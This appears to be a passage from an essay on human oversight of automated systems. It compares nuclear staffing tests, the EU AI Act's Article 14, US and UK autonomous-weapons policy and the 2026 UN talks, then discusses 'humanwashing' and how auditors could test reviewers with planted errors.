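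The same regulator also requires operators to pass an operating test every year, partly in a simulator, to keep their licences. Test results can change the staffing numbers too. NuScale wanted to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, which the staffing table did not cover. It put crews through simulated emergencies, and in 2021 the regulator accepted a minimum of three licensed operators. Such tests cover only faults that somebody thought of, as Bainbridge warned, but they are much better evidence of performance than a headcount.

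### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks emergency calls and safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. The Act does not cover military systems, and it leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

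- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This covers much of what Boardman and McNeish think real control requires, though Article 14 does not mention giving overseers enough time to decide.

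The clause on automation bias is unusual because it makes a psychological finding part of the law. But it requires only awareness, which an employer could provide with a short course. Training about the bias did not help the students in Skitka's study notice events that the aid had missed. A dispatcher could therefore meet the requirement and still overlook a cardiac arrest that triggered no alert.

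For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's carelessness but helps less when the photograph is poor, since both people compare the same image.

The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Developers of systems for most of the uses it lists, including emergency dispatch, assess their own compliance. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

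### American and British weapons policy

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define those levels. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive therefore allows weapons with a human on the loop or out of it.

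It also sets requirements that are easier to check. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and the controls must show trained operators what the system is doing. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person chooses the target, or to supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot in automatic mode would fit the second description.

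The second exemption treats a human choice as a sufficient safeguard, whatever the choice is based on. An officer who approves a building from Maven's list counts as having chosen the target, even if the officer knows only what is on the list. The testing requirement is closer to a performance rule, but it mainly concerns whether the weapon works as intended and does not set how many of the weapon's mistakes its operators must catch.

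British policy published in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, either through live supervision or through limits that people set beforehand. Another Ministry of Defence policy, JSP 936, gives guidelines for developing military AI. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from the British AI security laboratory LASR, describes the human in the loop as a necessary but temporary safeguard that may not keep up with faster systems. It recommends adding stress tests with real-world data, because human overseers can't catch problems that are hidden from them.

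Britain's new government has since increased its commitment to AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control in the country's targeting plans and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot tell whether its form of human involvement protects civilians.

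### Meaningful human control

Campaigners wanted a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the British group Article 36 with introducing the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Within a year, the term was central to the United Nations talks. It broadly means that a person must understand, direct and be accountable for a weapon's use of force, but it has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

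The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The process behind an action must respond to the reasons for and against it, and a person must own that process, so that responsibility for the result can be traced to someone. A drone that recognises tanks but cannot tell when a crew is surrendering fails the first condition, however many people approved its launch. If the officer who launched it did not know of this weakness, it would also be hard to say that the officer owned the process.

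According to Liu and Xu, the practical requirements are that people understand how the system decides, can correct it, and are answerable for what it does. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, likewise treats users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key part of control. Users can have this understanding without knowing how a neural network works inside. For example, a pilot who knows that a drone often confuses buses with troop carriers at dusk can decide not to launch it then.

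Liu and Xu also propose matching control to risk. Software could handle routine tasks alone, but in the riskiest ones, such as surgery and the use of weapons, it would only support a human who makes the final decision. This is too simple as a general rule, because earthquake alerts and emergency brakes also deal with deadly risks and would be less safe if they waited for a human. At Minab, by contrast, humans did have the final decision. How much a human decision protects people depends on the time and information available as well as the stakes.

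### The UN talks after November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on a set of "elements" for a future instrument after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

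*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the agreed description of such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a network of sensors and software, the parts of this combination may change from one strike to the next. EJIL: Talk! therefore warns that equipment such as a sensor might need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could supply data to one.

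According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the expert talks, the chair explained that a system can still count as an autonomous weapon if people give it a category of targets and it picks among them. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. On this reading, a Ukrainian drone that a pilot has locked onto one vehicle would probably not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the link then fails. Strikes from Maven's list would probably fall outside the description too, because an officer approves each one. A treaty based on this description could leave out much of the AI-assisted targeting now in use.

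The elements require "control and human judgment", but governments disagree about what this adds. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important and that each state should decide what form it takes. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France said that the technical details of testing were among the subjects still missing.

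The July draft had been more specific. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft's practical measures for human control and its demand for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC also wanted the draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry children in the afternoon, so a machine that attacks buses needs someone to check their current use, while a warship needs much less checking. Limiting the weapons to such military objects would protect civilians even when nobody could supervise an attack in real time.

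Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the September text left out some of the progress made but was enough to start treaty negotiations. The treaty's review conference in November did not start negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating such an agreement or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was sufficient. In September, China had asked only for a next step that everyone could accept, and India had asked for more time to deliberate without hindering legitimate research.

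*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a treaty supporter's viewpoint, traces how the draft's wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. The expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

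The conference's Swiss president and his government called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable. States have agreed to draft something for the first time in more than ten years of talks, but they still have to decide most of what a treaty would need to settle. The president told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Any one state can still block agreement on this.

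### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 article. He concluded that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*). Green argued that people often cannot, and that the policies then do harm. They make it acceptable to adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly correct it, and they let the agency avoid responsibility when the person does not.

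Suppose a county would refuse to buy a damage model that misses a fifth of the damaged houses, but accepts it once the vendor promises that staff will review every label. If the staff catch few of the misses, the promise has made residents less safe, because without it the county would have rejected the model. When a family is left in a ruined house, the reviewer who approved the label is also the easiest person to blame, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts.

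A rule can answer Green's objection by requiring that oversight be tested. Green himself wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review before they adopt an algorithm. NuScale had to do something similar before it could run its reactors with a smaller crew. Article 14 also partly avoids the objection, because it requires developers to make effective oversight possible rather than assuming that it is, but somebody still has to check whether they have succeeded.

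Another argument for keeping a person involved is that a person can refuse. A soldier can reject an attack for a reason no programmer foresaw, and a grid operator can distrust a forecast that the software has not flagged. The law of war also places its duties on states and people, so a court needs a person to hold responsible. These are good reasons, but they do not justify a rule that puts people where they lack the time or information to refuse. Accountability also does not require a person to approve each action. The official who bought the system or the commander who set its limits can answer for it, and often had more control over it than the operator.

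Green's objection therefore succeeds against rules that demand only presence. Against rules that demand a capability, it is a reason to ask for proof.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language about human involvement that makes a system look better than it is. They blame the metaphor of the loop. A person who controls a robot remotely is part of a real loop, because the robot's sensors send them information and their commands change what the sensors detect next. Someone whom colleagues keep "in the loop" by email only receives information and usually does nothing. A company can say a human is "in the loop" when a reviewer has only this passive role, and let customers imagine that the reviewer controls the system.

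Their claim that decision-making software contains no real loop applies better to a loan application than to a control room. When a TenneT operator opens a coupler, the operator sees the power flows change on the screen. But the claim does apply to an officer who approves a target from an old database entry, because nothing the officer sees before the strike would reveal that the entry was wrong.

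Wilson and colleagues also point out that the law can reward vague claims about human involvement. Some protections in the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a person to the process may remove them. A proposed EU law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved. Britain's data regulator says that human input must be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues find that developers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

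They advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but it could be unfair to an operator who is there to stop a very rare disaster and may have no visible effect for years. Deliberately planted errors could show whether that operator is effective.

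They infer from the review by Vaccaro and colleagues that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the review doesn't support this. It found only that people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI did alone. People's decisions could still improve as the model does.

### Which rules an auditor can check

The rules differ in how much an auditor could learn from checking them.

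| Rule | What it mainly demands | What an auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear staffing table | Presence | Rotas and licences | Whether the crew is alert |
| US nuclear operating tests | Performance | Results in the simulator | Response to unforeseen faults |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capability | Controls, instructions, training and authority | Share of errors that overseers catch |
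| Directive 3000.09 | Capability | Reviews and weapon tests | Whether the level of judgment was enough |
| British weapons policy | Capability | The form of involvement chosen, and the reasons | Whether it protects civilians |
| UN elements | Capability | Very little, while states choose their own methods | Whether control is more than nominal |

A rule that requires a human to be present is the easiest to audit, but the audit reveals the least. Auditing a rule on capability takes more work, because the auditor has to find out whether a reviewer has the authority and time to refuse. Only a performance audit shows whether people catch the machine's errors, and it needs a numerical standard to measure them against.

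To be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, a regulator can plant 29 errors and pass only teams that find them all. A team that caught exactly 90% of errors would find all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If the regulator allows one miss, it has to plant 46. An emergency centre could fit either number into a few training days, whereas waiting for 29 real errors might take years. The regulator must also count how many good recommendations reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

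A test like this measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the auditor plants, so the auditor must include errors in any database that reviewers and software share. Reviewers who know a test is under way may check more carefully than usual, so the auditor should mix the errors into ordinary exercises.

Armed forces could run these tests too, although they would probably keep the results secret. At the UN talks, Türkiye insisted that the elements should not require states to share source code or training data. An auditor could count how many false targets officers approved in an exercise without seeing either. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. States could include these counts without revealing how any weapon works.
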